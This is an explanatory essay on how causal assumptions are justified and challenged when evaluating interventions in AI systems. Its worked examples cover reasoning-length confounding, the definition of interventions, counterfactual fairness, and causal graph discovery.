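# How causal assumptions are justified and challenged when evaluating interventions in AI systems

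## What a causal claim about an AI system asserts

A causal claim is about what would happen if someone changed something. An engineer who assigns a human to review an AI agent's actions, or a bank that removes a variable from its lending model, expects the change to affect an outcome. That expectation is causal even if nobody uses the word. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) applies this view to many routine decisions about large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots). For example, introducing a new mixture of training data or a new prompt template is an intervention, an action that sets or changes one part of a system from outside.

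Records of a system's past behavior do not by themselves show whether a causal claim about it is true. Causal inference, a field mostly within statistics, studies which further assumptions would be enough to show this. Its three main vocabularies are built around potential outcomes, structural equations and causal graphs. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, translate between the three and show how analysts can use them together.

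### A claim about reasoning length

Many language models now write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought or a trace, before they answer. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers often come with longer traces than right ones, and that accuracy tends to rise with length up to a point and then fall. A developer who finds this pattern in the logs of a deployed model may conclude that forcing the model to write shorter traces would reduce its errors.

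The logs alone cannot support that conclusion, because nobody set the length of the traces, and the language model wrote longer ones for some questions than for others. Hard questions tend to lead to longer reasoning and more wrong answers, so length and error would rise together even if length did no harm. *ThinknCheck* (2026), which describes a small model for checking claims against evidence, reports the best accuracy at medium lengths but rejects a causal interpretation because longer chains went with harder cases.

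Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, show that such a pattern can almost disappear when similar traces are compared. They drew many answers to the same questions from each of 25 models. For Qwen3-4B in its thinking mode, length and accuracy had a correlation of -0.252. When they paired a shorter and a longer trace that answered the same question by the same plan, the correlation fell to about zero. Across the reasoning models that other groups had trained independently, the longer trace of a pair was right about half a percentage point less often on a mathematics benchmark. Wang and Reid's explanation is that a model's longer traces are disproportionately its harder attempts.

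### The parts of a causal model

Let A stand for reasoning length, Y for errors and Z for the difficulty of the question. A causal model consists of variables like these and specifies which directly affect which. Its structural equations give each variable's value as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the analyst left out. Here no other variable in the causal model affects difficulty, length depends on difficulty, and errors depend on both.

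The causal graph shows the same thing, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no cycles: Z → A, Z → Y and A → Y. Each arrow the analyst leaves out is also an assumption. Leaving out an arrow from A to Z, for example, means assuming that a longer trace does not make the question harder.

A structural equation looks like a regression equation, but it also describes what happens under an intervention. To represent do(A = a), which means setting the length to a, the analyst replaces the equation for A with the constant a and leaves the other equations unchanged. Wang and colleagues use the term autonomy for the condition that the other equations stay the same, and they warn that real systems can violate it. For example, a model that stops after 200 words because it has finished may err at a different rate from one that an engineer cuts off at 200 words. If so, the old equation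 for errors no longer applies.

A potential outcome, written Y(a), is the number of errors that a given run would have if its length were a. Each run has one potential outcome for every possible length, but the log contains only the one for the length that occurred. The effect on a single run, Y(short) - Y(long), therefore can't be calculated from the log, because at least one of the two numbers is missing. Analysts mostly estimate average effects over many runs instead.

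Two more terms describe a variable's position in the graph. Difficulty is a confounder, a common cause of the intervened-on variable and the outcome, so the two can correlate even if neither affects the other. A mediator is a variable through which the intervention affects the outcome. Checking is a plausible mediator here because a longer trace leaves room to verify a result. In the cases where Wang and Reid found that longer traces did better, the extra text contained more verification, while elaboration alone made no difference.

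A collider is a common effect of two variables, and comparing only cases with the same value of it creates a false association between them. Suppose a team keeps a trace for inspection if it is very long or if its answer is wrong. Every short trace in the collection then has a wrong answer, so brevity looks harmful there even if length and error are unrelated. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes a more serious case, in which police stop people partly because of their race and partly for unrecorded reasons that also predict drug possession. Among the people stopped, race and possession can be associated even if they are unrelated in the population.

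### Three graphs that predict equally well

In *Position*, Loftus (2024) draws three small graphs for a variable X that predicts an outcome Y. In the first, X causes Y; in the second, Y causes X; in the third, another variable Z causes both. A formula that predicts Y from X may be equally accurate in all three cases, so predictive accuracy gives no reason to prefer any of the graphs. But the graphs differ in what they imply about interventions, because setting X changes Y in the first graph and not in the other two.

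All three explanations are plausible for a link between reasoning length and errors. Length may cause errors, because each added step is another chance to go wrong. Errors may cause length, if a wrong step early on leads the model to spend many more steps on repairs. Or the difficulty of the problem may cause both. A developer who can control only the length may be able to predict errors from it very well and still not know whether a cap on length is worth building.

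### A worked example

The disagreement can go as far as a change of sign. Loftus and colleagues give a linear system in general form, with a confounder Z, an exposure A and an outcome Y; the numbers here are one instance of it. Difficulty Z and the two noise terms, U and V, are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and all quantities are measured from their averages:

A = Z + U

Y = -0.5A + 2Z + V

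By construction, then, an extra unit of reasoning removes half an error, and an extra unit of difficulty adds two errors directly.

Suppose an analyst has logs of A and Y and fits a straight line to predict Y from A. The slope is the covariance of A and Y divided by the variance of A. The variance of A is 1 + 1 = 2. V contributes nothing to the covariance, so by the second equation it is -0.5 times the variance of A plus 2 times the covariance of A and Z, or (-0.5 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 1. The slope is therefore 1/2 = +0.5, which means that longer traces go with more errors.

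To model the intervention, the analyst removes the first equation and substitutes A = a into the second, which gives Y = -0.5a + 2Z + V. Setting the length doesn't change the questions, so difficulty and noise still average zero. The expected number of errors is therefore E[Y | do(A = a)] = -0.5a, which falls by 0.5 with each added unit of length. The developer who shortens the reasoning by one unit to remove 0.5 errors will instead add 0.5 on average.

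The two answers differ because length is correlated with difficulty in the logs. A trace one unit longer belongs, on average, to a question half a unit harder. The added difficulty causes one more error, which outweighs the half an error that the longer reasoning removes. When someone sets the length regardless of the question, length no longer indicates difficulty.

Collecting more logs does not help, because the line only gets closer to +0.5. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) describes the same trade-off in evaluating language models when the choice of model is confounded. Estimates from logged outcomes alone have low variance but are biased by the confounding, while estimates from a small experiment avoid this bias but are noisy.

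Loftus's three graphs can also reproduce these logs exactly. If all the noise is normally distributed, the four systems below generate the same joint distribution of length and errors, with variances of 2 and 3.5 and a covariance of 1.

| Causal graph | Equations | Slope in the logs | Effect on errors of raising length by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z → A, Z → Y, A → Y | A = Z + noise; Y = -0.5A + 2Z + noise | +0.5 | -0.5 |
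| A → Y | A = noise (variance 2); Y = 0.5A + noise (variance 3) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Y → A | Y = noise (variance 3.5); A = (2/7)Y + noise (variance 12/7) | +0.5 | 0 |
| Z → A, Z → Y | A = Z + noise; Y = Z + noise (variance 2.5) | +0.5 | 0 |

### Estimand and identification

The quantity in the last column is an estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question. The analyst states it before choosing a method of estimating it. For the claim about reasoning length, it could be E[Y | do(A = short)] - E[Y | do(A = long)], averaged over the questions that users send. The choice of questions matters. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorted questions by how often a model solved them and found that accuracy varied with length mainly on those it solved some of the time, and varied little on easy questions and the hardest ones. If the same holds for forced changes of length, an average over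 mostly easy questions would be near zero and hide any effect on the questions the model sometimes solves.

An estimand is identified when the assumptions and the available data together determine a single value for it. Logs of A and Y alone do not determine one, as the table shows, but logs that also record Z do if the analyst assumes the graph in the table's top row. Among runs of the same difficulty z, expected errors are -0.5a + 2z, so the slope within each level of difficulty is -0.5, and averaging over the levels gives the effect of the intervention. According to Wang and colleagues, this adjustment requires that Z account for all the confounding, that every length being compared occur at every difficulty, and that a run that happened to have length a show the outcome it would have had if someone had set its length to a.

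The hard part is usually establishing that all the confounding is accounted for, as research on reasoning length illustrates. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) generated 16 traces per question from each of ten models and compared traces only within a question, which removes question difficulty as a confounder without measuring it. Shorter traces still tended to be more accurate. But traces for the same question differ in other ways that can confound the comparison. The share of steps in abandoned branches predicted errors more consistently than length did, and a trace with more dead ends will be both longer and more often wrong.

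Wang and Reid also held the plan constant, and most of the association disappeared. Their number is a better estimate of the same effect only if the plan is a confounder, meaning that the model commits to it before the length is determined. If a length limit leads the model to pick a different plan, the plan is a mediator, and holding it constant removes part of the effect that the developer asked about. The result is then an estimate of the effect of wordiness within a given approach, which is a different estimand. The logged traces came from models without a length limit, so they are not evidence of how a limit would affect the choice of plan.

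### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he outlines in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Association concerns what to expect after seeing something, such as how many errors are likely given that a trace is long. Intervention concerns what would happen if someone did something, such as how many errors there would be if an engineer capped the trace's length. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, such as whether a specific long trace that gave a wrong answer would have given the right one had it been shorter.

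In the worked example, the association is +0.5 and the effect of intervention is -0.5. A counterfactual about a single run also requires working out that run's noise, V. If a run has difficulty 1, length 2 and 3 errors, the equation for Y gives V = 2, because -0.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 2 = 3. With the same noise and a length of 0, the equation gives 4 errors, so the long reasoning prevented one error in this run.

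Evidence for a claim at one level does not by itself establish a claim at the next. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. For almost any causal model, there is another that agrees with it on everything at a lower level but disagrees at a higher one. "Almost any" means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception.

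The table above shows the gap between association and intervention. The gap between intervention and counterfactual is harder to see because even a perfect experiment doesn't close it. A medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues carries over directly to AI systems. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a run has a long or short trace, and half the answers are right in either case. In one system, trace length never affects whether a run succeeds. In another, every run that would succeed with a long trace would fail with a short one, and vice versa. Both systems give the same result in every experiment on length. But if a run with a long trace gave a wrong answer, a short trace would also have failed in the first system and would have succeeded in the second.

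Loftus and colleagues construct a fairness example in which a predictor's decision would flip for every person if that person's race were different, even though its decision rates for the two groups are equal. Counterfactual claims therefore need assumptions about how the potential outcomes of a single case are related. No experiment can check these assumptions, because only one of the outcomes can be observed for each case.

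The claim about reasoning length is at the level of intervention, and there is some evidence at that level. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, instructed seven models to answer briefly, in under 50 words for mathematics problems, and the accuracy of the large models rose by 26 percentage points. This is much better evidence than a correlation in logs. But the test used only 115 of 1,485 problems, selected because large models had done worse on them than small ones, and a change of prompt has more room to help where the usual prompt fails. On one of the five datasets, brevity did not narrow the gap between large and small models at all, and prompts that demanded the answer alone lowered accuracy for both large and small models.

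*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), which concerns research on the internal workings of models, uses the term "rung mismatch" for evidence at a lower level than the claim it is meant to support. The term comes from picturing the levels as a ladder. The paper distinguishes this from a second fault, in which the evidence is of the right kind but is still consistent with several answers.

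### What "a priori" means here

If data from one level do not determine the answers at the next, an analyst who wants those answers has to add an a priori assumption. In causal inference, "a priori" means that the analyst brings the assumption to the data rather than inferring it from them. The assumption may well rest on other experience, whereas in philosophy the phrase usually describes knowledge that does not depend on experience. For example, it is safe to assume that a question's difficulty affects length, and not the reverse, because the question existed before the model began to reason. The analyst knows this from how the system works, since the correlation between the two columns of the log would look the same if length affected difficulty.

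An a priori assumption can be wrong, and a later experiment may show that it is. According to Loftus, causal models make more assumptions than predictive ones but allow more conclusions. Developers who act on a causal claim make these assumptions even if they never draw the graph. A developer who caps reasoning length because of the +0.5 slope has in effect assumed the second row of the table, in which length causes errors and nothing causes both.

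## Defining the intervention so that the claim can be wrong

The notation do(A = short) doesn't specify how to shorten a model's reasoning. A developer could, for example, add an instruction to the prompt, cut the model off after 200 words or retrain it on shorter traces. These actions might shorten the reasoning by the same amount but have different effects on errors. So a claim about do(A = short) has no definite test until it specifies the action.

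Causal modelers often leave the definition of an intervention implicit. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows that the most natural definition makes a causal model impossible to refute.

### Omar's three attempts

Their paper opens with an invented dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, which both average zero and have variances of 1 and 2 and a covariance of 1. He is sure that no unmeasured variable affects both, but he doesn't know whether A causes B or B causes A. Sofia is certain that A causes B, and she proposes a test that looks decisive. If she is right, A should keep its old distribution when Omar sets B to 5, because changing an effect does not change its cause. If B caused A instead, the average of A would move to 2.5.

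Omar's first attempt leaves B varying around zero, so Sofia asks him to try again. On his second attempt, B is 5 in every case, but A is now 1 in every case. Omar asks whether this means A does not cause B. Sofia says he must have intervened on A as well and tells him to change only B. On the third attempt, B is always 5 and A has its old distribution, and Sofia says her prediction was right.

Her first objection is fair, since Omar had not done what they agreed. The second is a problem because Sofia's only evidence that Omar intervened on A is that A changed, and the test was meant to establish whether A would change. Her prediction is now that if Omar makes B equal 5 and A keeps its distribution, then B will equal 5 and A will have its old distribution. That is true whichever way the arrow points. Someone who believes that B causes A could dismiss the third attempt in the same way, by saying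 that Omar set B to 5 and separately returned A to its old distribution.

A similar dispute could arise over human review of an AI agent's actions. Suppose a company claims that review reduces harmful actions, introduces it and finds no reduction. A manager then says that the reviewers were approving everything without looking, so there was no real review. This may be true, and records of how long the reviewers spent on each action could support it. But if the only evidence of poor review is that harm did not fall, the manager has defined review as whatever reduces harm, and no trial can count against the company's claim.

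### Why the problem is general

Sofia's rule comes directly from the definition of an intervention in a causal model, which Jørgensen and colleagues write as three conditions. The action must give the targeted variables the intended values or distribution, it must leave every other variable related to its direct causes as before, and it must not create any dependence that the graph rules out. They prove that an action meets all three conditions exactly when its results match the model's prediction. This implies their circularity result, that every causal model that fits the pre-intervention data also passes every experiment. In the earlier table, length causes errors in one row and errors cause length in another, and under Sofia's rule no experiment could refute either.

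The result qualifies a point Loftus makes in favor of causal models, that experiments can refute them in more ways than they can refute predictive models. Jørgensen and colleagues cite this as a common view that assumes agreement on what counts as manipulating X.

A better rule might seem to be the solution. The paper lists four requirements that such a rule should meet, each of which looks reasonable:

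- If an action has the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- One action does not count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the analyst has listed.
- An action that creates a dependence the graph rules out does not count as an intervention.

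The impossibility result is that any rule that meets all four requirements is equivalent to Sofia's. If such a rule counts an action as some intervention, the fourth requirement ensures that the action's results fit the graph. Some intervention in the model would therefore produce exactly these results, even if it has to change every variable at once. Under the third requirement, the analyst can add that intervention to the list without affecting the first classification. The action then counts as the added intervention too, under the first requirement. The second requires the model to predict the same results for both interventions, so the original prediction was correct and the rule admits only actions that agree with the model.

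### Rules that allow a model to fail

The analyst must therefore give up at least one requirement. One option is to count an action as setting B whenever B ends up with its intended value, whatever else changes. Under this single-node rule, Omar's second attempt refutes Sofia's model, and his third refutes the model in which B causes A. The rule gives up the second requirement, because an action that changes several variables counts as several interventions with conflicting predictions. It is also harsh, because it rejects Sofia's model for Omar's clumsiness even though the paper assumes she is right about A and B.

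Another option is to accept only perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from its usual causes. An analyst who adopts this rule can't explain away a surprising result by saying that the action also subtly changed how another variable responds to its causes. The paper gives a simplified example using total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL. Each unit of LDL raises a heart disease score by 2, and each unit of HDL lowers it by 1. LDL and HDL vary equally and independently, so in the recorded data each extra unit of total cholesterol is associated with an average increase of 0.5 in the score. But an action that raises total cholesterol by one unit through LDL raises the score by 2. Under the perfect-intervention rule, this result refutes a model in which each unit of total cholesterol raises the score by 0.5. Under Sofia's rule, a defender of the model could say that the action had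 also intervened on heart disease.

This rule does not meet the first requirement, because an action may behave exactly like an imperfect intervention in the model and still not count as one. A good model also fails under this rule if even one available action cuts one variable off from its causes and only alters another, and such actions are hard to rule out.

The cholesterol example also shows that some variables are poor targets for any intervention. Raising HDL by one unit adds as much to the total as raising LDL by the same amount, but it lowers the disease score. "The effect of raising total cholesterol" therefore has no single value until someone says how to raise it. Jørgensen and colleagues show that under the single-node rule, neither direction of the arrow gives a valid model of the two variables.

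The paper suggests a third rule, closer to common sense, which counts only the simplest action that brings the variable to its value. If people who were paid to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week took up hard exercise to compensate, few would accept this as a test of what smoking does to heart health. The rule excludes this case because smoking plus exercise is not the simplest action. Requiring everything else to stay fixed would not work, because smokers also take breaks and carry lighters, and their heart health has to be free to change.

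Someone has to supply a measure of simplicity from outside the model, and whether the model is judged correct can depend on that measure. In one example, a figure can go to any of six positions. Three are on the left, and two of those three carry a reward. The model predicts that going left earns a reward two times in three. This is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick a left position at random. But if the simplest way is the one with the fewest steps, the figure always goes to the left position without a reward, and the model is wrong.

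None of the rules is clearly best, but an analyst rarely needs a universal one. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that successful science often relies on unstated restrictions, which protocols and conventions help to enforce. A team testing an AI system can state these restrictions by describing the action in advance and choosing a way to check whether it took place without using the outcome. For example, the team may verify that the 200-word limit was active or that a reviewer opened the file, but it may not infer either from a fall in errors. An artificial neural network is an unusually easy case because an experimenter can set a neuron's activation directly, and there is little doubt about what counts as doing so.

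### When past data can justify treating an action as an intervention

A protocol fixes what the action is, but someone who has only logs also needs a reason to think that the action will behave like the model's do(X = x). Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) look for such a reason in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*. They imagine an author whose data suggest that romance novels sell better than science fiction. The genre variable records what the bookseller assigned. An experienced science fiction writer could set this variable to "romance" by writing a poor romance, or by writing science fiction designed to fool the bookseller's algorithm, and there is no reason to expect the same sales from both.

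Johnston and colleagues find it too strict to call a causal question badly posed because several different actions could change X. For example, a new diet also changes which supermarket aisles a person walks down, but nobody has to rule out every such side effect before concluding that losing weight will probably help. To answer the question, it would be enough to assume that the outcome responds to X the same way in the logs as under any action the decision maker might take. But they show that this assumption makes a large enough set of logs interchangeable with experimental data, which is usually unreasonable.

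Their alternative rests on three conditions. The first is precedent, meaning that people have already done whatever the decision maker might do, in the same circumstances, and the results are in the data, even if the decision maker doesn't know which records they are. The second is a version of the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the separate processes in a system are not finely tuned to one another. The third is that the data show a particular conditional independence, meaning that once X is known, some other variable carries no further information about Y. Roughly, if different ways of reaching the same X had different effects, traces of the difference should remain in the data unless they happened to cancel exactly, which independent mechanisms make implausible. Together, the three conditions justify treating the action as an intervention on X.

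Whether an intervention has a precedent is easier to judge than most causal assumptions, and the answer can differ between ways of shortening a model's reasoning. An instruction to be brief has a precedent in a chatbot's logs if users have often asked it for brief answers, but a hard cutoff has none if nobody has ever imposed one. Adding a new kind of reviewer also has no precedent, even if there are many records of the agent working without review.

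### Counterfactual fairness

When an auditor asks whether a lending model treats applicants differently because of their race, the intervention is especially hard to define, since nobody can assign a race to an applicant. One influential fairness criterion nonetheless does so within a causal model. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group.

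For the exact definition, let A be the protected attribute, X the other recorded facts about a person, U the unrecorded background factors and Ŷ the prediction. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every x and a, every possible prediction y and every alternative value a′,

P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a).

The left side is the distribution of predictions for a person as they are, and the right side is what that distribution would have been with the attribute set to a′. The analyst calculates the right side as for the single run in the worked example, by inferring U from the person's record, changing A and recomputing everything that A affects, including parts of X.

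Kusner and colleagues illustrate the definition with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. In a simple linear version, let A be 1 for that group and 0 for others, let U be aggressiveness, let the preference for red be X = A + U, and let the accident risk be U. An insurer that ignores race and prices by X unfairly charges members of the group one unit more for the same risk. Pricing by X - A is fair because subtracting A recovers U, which does not depend on race.

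This verdict depends on the equation for X. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) considers a model in which U takes a different value for the same person when A changes. As with other counterfactual assumptions, no experiment can tell the two models apart, but the choice affects whether a predictor is counterfactually fair. Silva also co-wrote the original paper, which acknowledged this limit. Verdicts can also change with the causal graph.

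### Whether anyone can intervene on race or gender

A more basic objection is that A←a′ may not describe a coherent change. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) develops this objection using graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments because women applied more often to the more competitive ones. Pearl's graph of the case has arrows from sex to department choice and from both to admission. Pearl interprets the direct arrow from sex to admission as intentional discrimination. To isolate that arrow, an analyst can imagine sending every applicant to the mathematics department and changing only the sex reported on the form.

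This calculation assumes modularity, which Wang and colleagues call autonomy. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that it holds for sex or race. They argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. If these include the expectations and practices that steer women toward some departments, then removing them while holding sex fixed changes what it means to be a woman in that society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose replacing causal graphs with diagrams of what constitutes a group. Such diagrams could help people debate which practices are discriminatory, but a developer who wants to predict the effect of changing an algorithm would still need a causal model.

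Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what race would have to be for a claim such as "if Nora had not been Latina, she would have received the loan" to make sense. Racial skeptics hold that races do not exist, which leaves nothing to change. Social constructivists hold that history and power created racial categories, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that one person's race can be changed apart from that context. They regard the remaining view, that race is a biological trait, as scientifically outdated.

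Kasirzadeh and Smart's argument is weaker than Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's. A person's category can be socially constructed and still be changed, as when a government grants citizenship. They also describe counterfactual fairness as keeping a person's other features the same, whereas the definition lets everything that race affects change with it. But they rightly ask how anyone knows what race does not affect. In the law school example, Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex influenced both grades and entrance test scores, so they could not safely use any recorded feature and had to postulate an unobserved variable for a student's knowledge.

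Kusner and colleagues answer the general objection by arguing that an intervention on race can be shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which might be possible alone even if nobody could carry out all of them together. One of these is changing how an employer perceives an applicant's race, as résumé audits do. *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019) describes the best-known audit, in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés that were identical except for randomly assigned names, such as Emily and Greg or Lakisha and Jamal, and compared callback rates. An auditor can test a hiring algorithm in the same way by submitting each application twice under different names.

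Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this reply because, without an agreed account of race, there is no agreed account of what it means to perceive it. The essay in Phenomenal World argues more specifically that researchers compare Greg with Jamal, rather than Katie with Claire, because the first pair of names carries a social history, so the design already relies on more than a surface trait. And if being Black in the US labor market partly consists in facing barriers to building a strong résumé, giving two applicants identical résumés removes part of the racial difference between them.

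These criticisms limit what an audit measures, but it still measures the effect of changing a name on callbacks from those employers. The auditor needs a theory of race to choose the names and to explain why a difference in callbacks is wrong, but not to estimate the difference. A finding of no difference is also narrow, because a lender's algorithm could ignore names and still deny loans by zip code, which is how redlining excluded Black applicants.

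Silva objects to a different step in the argument. An aspect of race could be a cause even if no single intervention controls every aspect. The cholesterol example supports this, because interventions on LDL and HDL have definite effects although an intervention on total cholesterol is ambiguous.

To test whether critics hold other methods to the same standard, Loftus proposes checking whether an objection to a causal model applies equally to a predictive model with the same variables. If a column labeled "race" measures race poorly, that is a problem for both a causal graph and a table of approval rates by group. But Loftus accepts that it is fair to criticize causal models in particular because race can't be manipulated, since only they are used to make claims about setting it, and suggests revising them in response.

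The objection succeeds against claims about "the effect of race" that name no action, but not against claims about the effect of a name, a photograph or a zip code on a particular decision, which an auditor can test. Counterfactual fairness falls between these cases. It concerns the whole attribute, so its verdicts depend on a model of everything race affects, and part of that model can't be tested by experiment. Silva describes the criterion as a way of carrying out a value judgment about what information a prediction should exclude. It can serve that purpose if its users also defend the judgment.

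### A checklist

Anyone making or judging a claim about an intervention can ask five questions, and the answers should be written down before the results arrive. The third needs particular care, because a side effect first mentioned after a disappointing result may be only an excuse, like Sofia's. When the claim concerns a social category, Kasirzadeh and Smart add further questions, including which conception of the category the team has adopted, whom it consulted and what it loses by turning the category into a variable. The answers below are for two hypothetical studies.

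| Question | Human review of an AI agent | Name-swap audit of a hiring model |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The company that runs the agent | An outside auditor |
| On what? | Any command that deletes data, which now waits for a reviewer's approval | The name on each application |
| What else does the action change? | The time each task takes and the reviewers' workload | Anything else the name suggests, such as age or class |
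| Compared with what? | The same agent without review | The same application under its original name |
| For which cases? | Maintenance tasks on the company's own servers | Applications the employer received last year |

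## Justifying the arrows in the graph, and the missing ones

After defining the intervention, the analyst can draw the causal graph. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one, because a missing arrow means that one variable has no direct effect on another, while an arrow allows an effect of any size, including zero.

In the worked example on reasoning length, wrongly omitting an arrow does more harm than wrongly adding one. Suppose difficulty has no effect on errors, but an analyst draws the arrow anyway and adjusts for difficulty. The estimate is still correct, at -0.5 errors per unit of length, but it is less precise. Half the variation in length comes from difficulty, so the analyst needs about twice as many logs to make up for the lost precision. If difficulty does affect errors and the analyst leaves the arrow out, the estimate is +0.5 instead of -0.5, and collecting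 more logs does not correct it.

A useful causal graph has to leave out some possible connections, and each omission needs a reason. An analyst can't draw every possible arrow, because a causal graph has no cycles and each arrow therefore rules out its reverse. If the analyst allows for an unrecorded common cause behind every pair of variables, they can no longer identify any effect from the logs.

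### Reasons from outside the data

The best reason for drawing or omitting an arrow is often knowledge of how engineers built the system. Suppose a company's software decides which of an AI agent's commands to send to a human reviewer based only on the type of command. Then the user, the time of day and the difficulty of the task can affect review only through the type of command, and the analyst can leave out direct arrows from them to review. This reasoning fails when the system has a causal path that its designers did not intend. For example, if staff switch off the review step during outages, when the agent also makes more mistakes, outages are a confounder that does not appear in the code.

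Random assignment is an even stronger justification, but for fewer missing arrows. If a coin flip decides which tasks get a review, nothing about the task can affect the assignment, including features nobody has thought of. This justifies leaving out every arrow into the assignment, but no other arrows. It does not show, for example, that review works only by blocking commands, because information that a reviewer is present may also change how the agent acts.

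Order in time justifies leaving out an arrow from a later event to an earlier one. It is weak evidence for an arrow from the earlier event to the later one, because the two may share a cause. For example, a manager who expects a risky data migration may add reviewers the week before. The migration then causes incidents after the added review, even if review prevents some of them. Order in time is also unclear for variables that cover a period. Incidents early in a month can lead to more review later that month, so monthly totals of review and incidents have no clear order.

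Earlier experiments are good evidence that an arrow exists, at least for the systems tested. Hakim's trial supports an arrow from a brevity instruction to accuracy for seven models on selected problems, and applying it to another model requires a further assumption. Experiments are weaker evidence for a missing arrow. A result of "no effect" still leaves a range of possible values around zero, and an average of zero can hide effects that cancel out, as in the coin-flip example from Bareinboim and colleagues.

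Experts can draw on all of this evidence, but they often disagree. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) collects four recent graphs that researchers built with experts. For one, a graph of Alzheimer's disease, five experts differed substantially, and the researchers who built it kept any arrow that at least two experts supported, even if the other three had left it out. Experts can also agree because they share their field's mistakes.

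In a study of bus delays in Sweden, experts listed only some arrows that must exist and some that cannot, and left the rest open. When Srivastava and colleagues gave a graph-learning method the list of impossible arrows, the share of its proposed arrows that were correct rose from 64% to 70%, and it found as many of the true arrows as before. An analyst can do the same by marking each missing arrow as either ruled out or not considered.

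### Learning the graph from data

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the graph from the data. One of the best known, PC, begins with a link between every two variables. It removes a link if conditioning on other variables makes the two statistically independent, then works out the direction of some of the remaining links. GES instead searches for the graph with the best score for fit and simplicity. LiNGAM assumes linear equations with non-normal noise, which can reveal directions that PC and GES leave open.

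The main difficulty is that different graphs can imply the same independences. If A affects Z and Z affects Y, then A and Y are independent once Z is known. The same is true if both arrows point the other way, or if Z causes both A and Y. The PC algorithm can't distinguish these three graphs, however much data it has. It can identify a collider, where A and Y both affect Z, because A and Y are then independent but become dependent once Z is known.

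PC also treats independence as evidence of a missing arrow, which is a mistake when two effects cancel. Change one number in the worked example, so that each unit of reasoning removes one error instead of half an error:

A = Z + U

Y = -A + 2Z + V

The covariance of length and errors is now (-1 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 0. Length has a larger effect on errors than before, but the two are uncorrelated, so PC removes the link between them at the first test. Difficulty is still correlated with both, so PC classifies it as a collider and draws arrows to it from length and errors. Those arrows are wrong, because the question's difficulty is set before the model starts reasoning. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but in a small sample a near-cancellation can have the same result.

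These algorithms also do poorly on many realistic graphs. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of proposed arrows that are correct) and recall (the share of true arrows found), and equals 1 for a perfect match. On the Alzheimer's graph, Srivastava and colleagues report an F1 of 0.51 for PC with one test of independence and 0.27 with another. On a graph of COVID-19 complications with 63 variables, no algorithm scored above 0.04.

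### Dawid's warning

Even a graph that captures every independence correctly is not yet a causal model. The statistician Philip Dawid made this point in *Beware of the DAG!* (2010) about graphs of this kind, which are called directed acyclic graphs (DAGs). He argued that using them to draw causal conclusions from purely observational data needs more explicit justification than it usually receives, and that analysts should keep the formal causal language separate from their intuitive causal assumptions.

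The same graph can be read as a statistical claim or a causal one. A ← Z → Y and A → Z → Y are statistically equivalent because they imply the same independences, but they conflict as causal claims because setting A can change Y only in the second. A discovery algorithm finds independences, so its output has only the statistical meaning, even when drawn with arrowheads.

In *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024), Dawid suggests that the cleanest solution is to add nodes for the interventions themselves. In the example of reasoning length, a new node F would indicate whether the model or an engineer determined the length. F has an arrow to length but none to errors. The missing arrow means that, for a given length and difficulty, errors don't depend on how the length was determined. As the discussion of autonomy noted, a hard cutoff at 200 words may violate this assumption, and Dawid's graph lets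 a critic see where to object. In *Causation and decision* (2022), Pearl finds Dawid's later framework compatible with ordinary causal graphs in many respects.

### Graphs proposed by language models

If the data can't supply the causal assumptions, a language model might, since its training text includes much of what experts have written. But some of the models that seemed to do very well in early tests had memorized the answers. When Srivastava and colleagues gave a model only a graph's name and variables, it reproduced every arrow in three small graphs that researchers had used for decades, but none in the four recent graphs. A method that builds graphs by questioning a language model had an F1 of 0.93 on one of the old graphs, about lung disease, and 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph.

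*Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution* (Batool, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared the approaches on five graphs of 5 to 11 variables each. The models mostly could not recall these variables. The table gives F1 scores for some of the methods.

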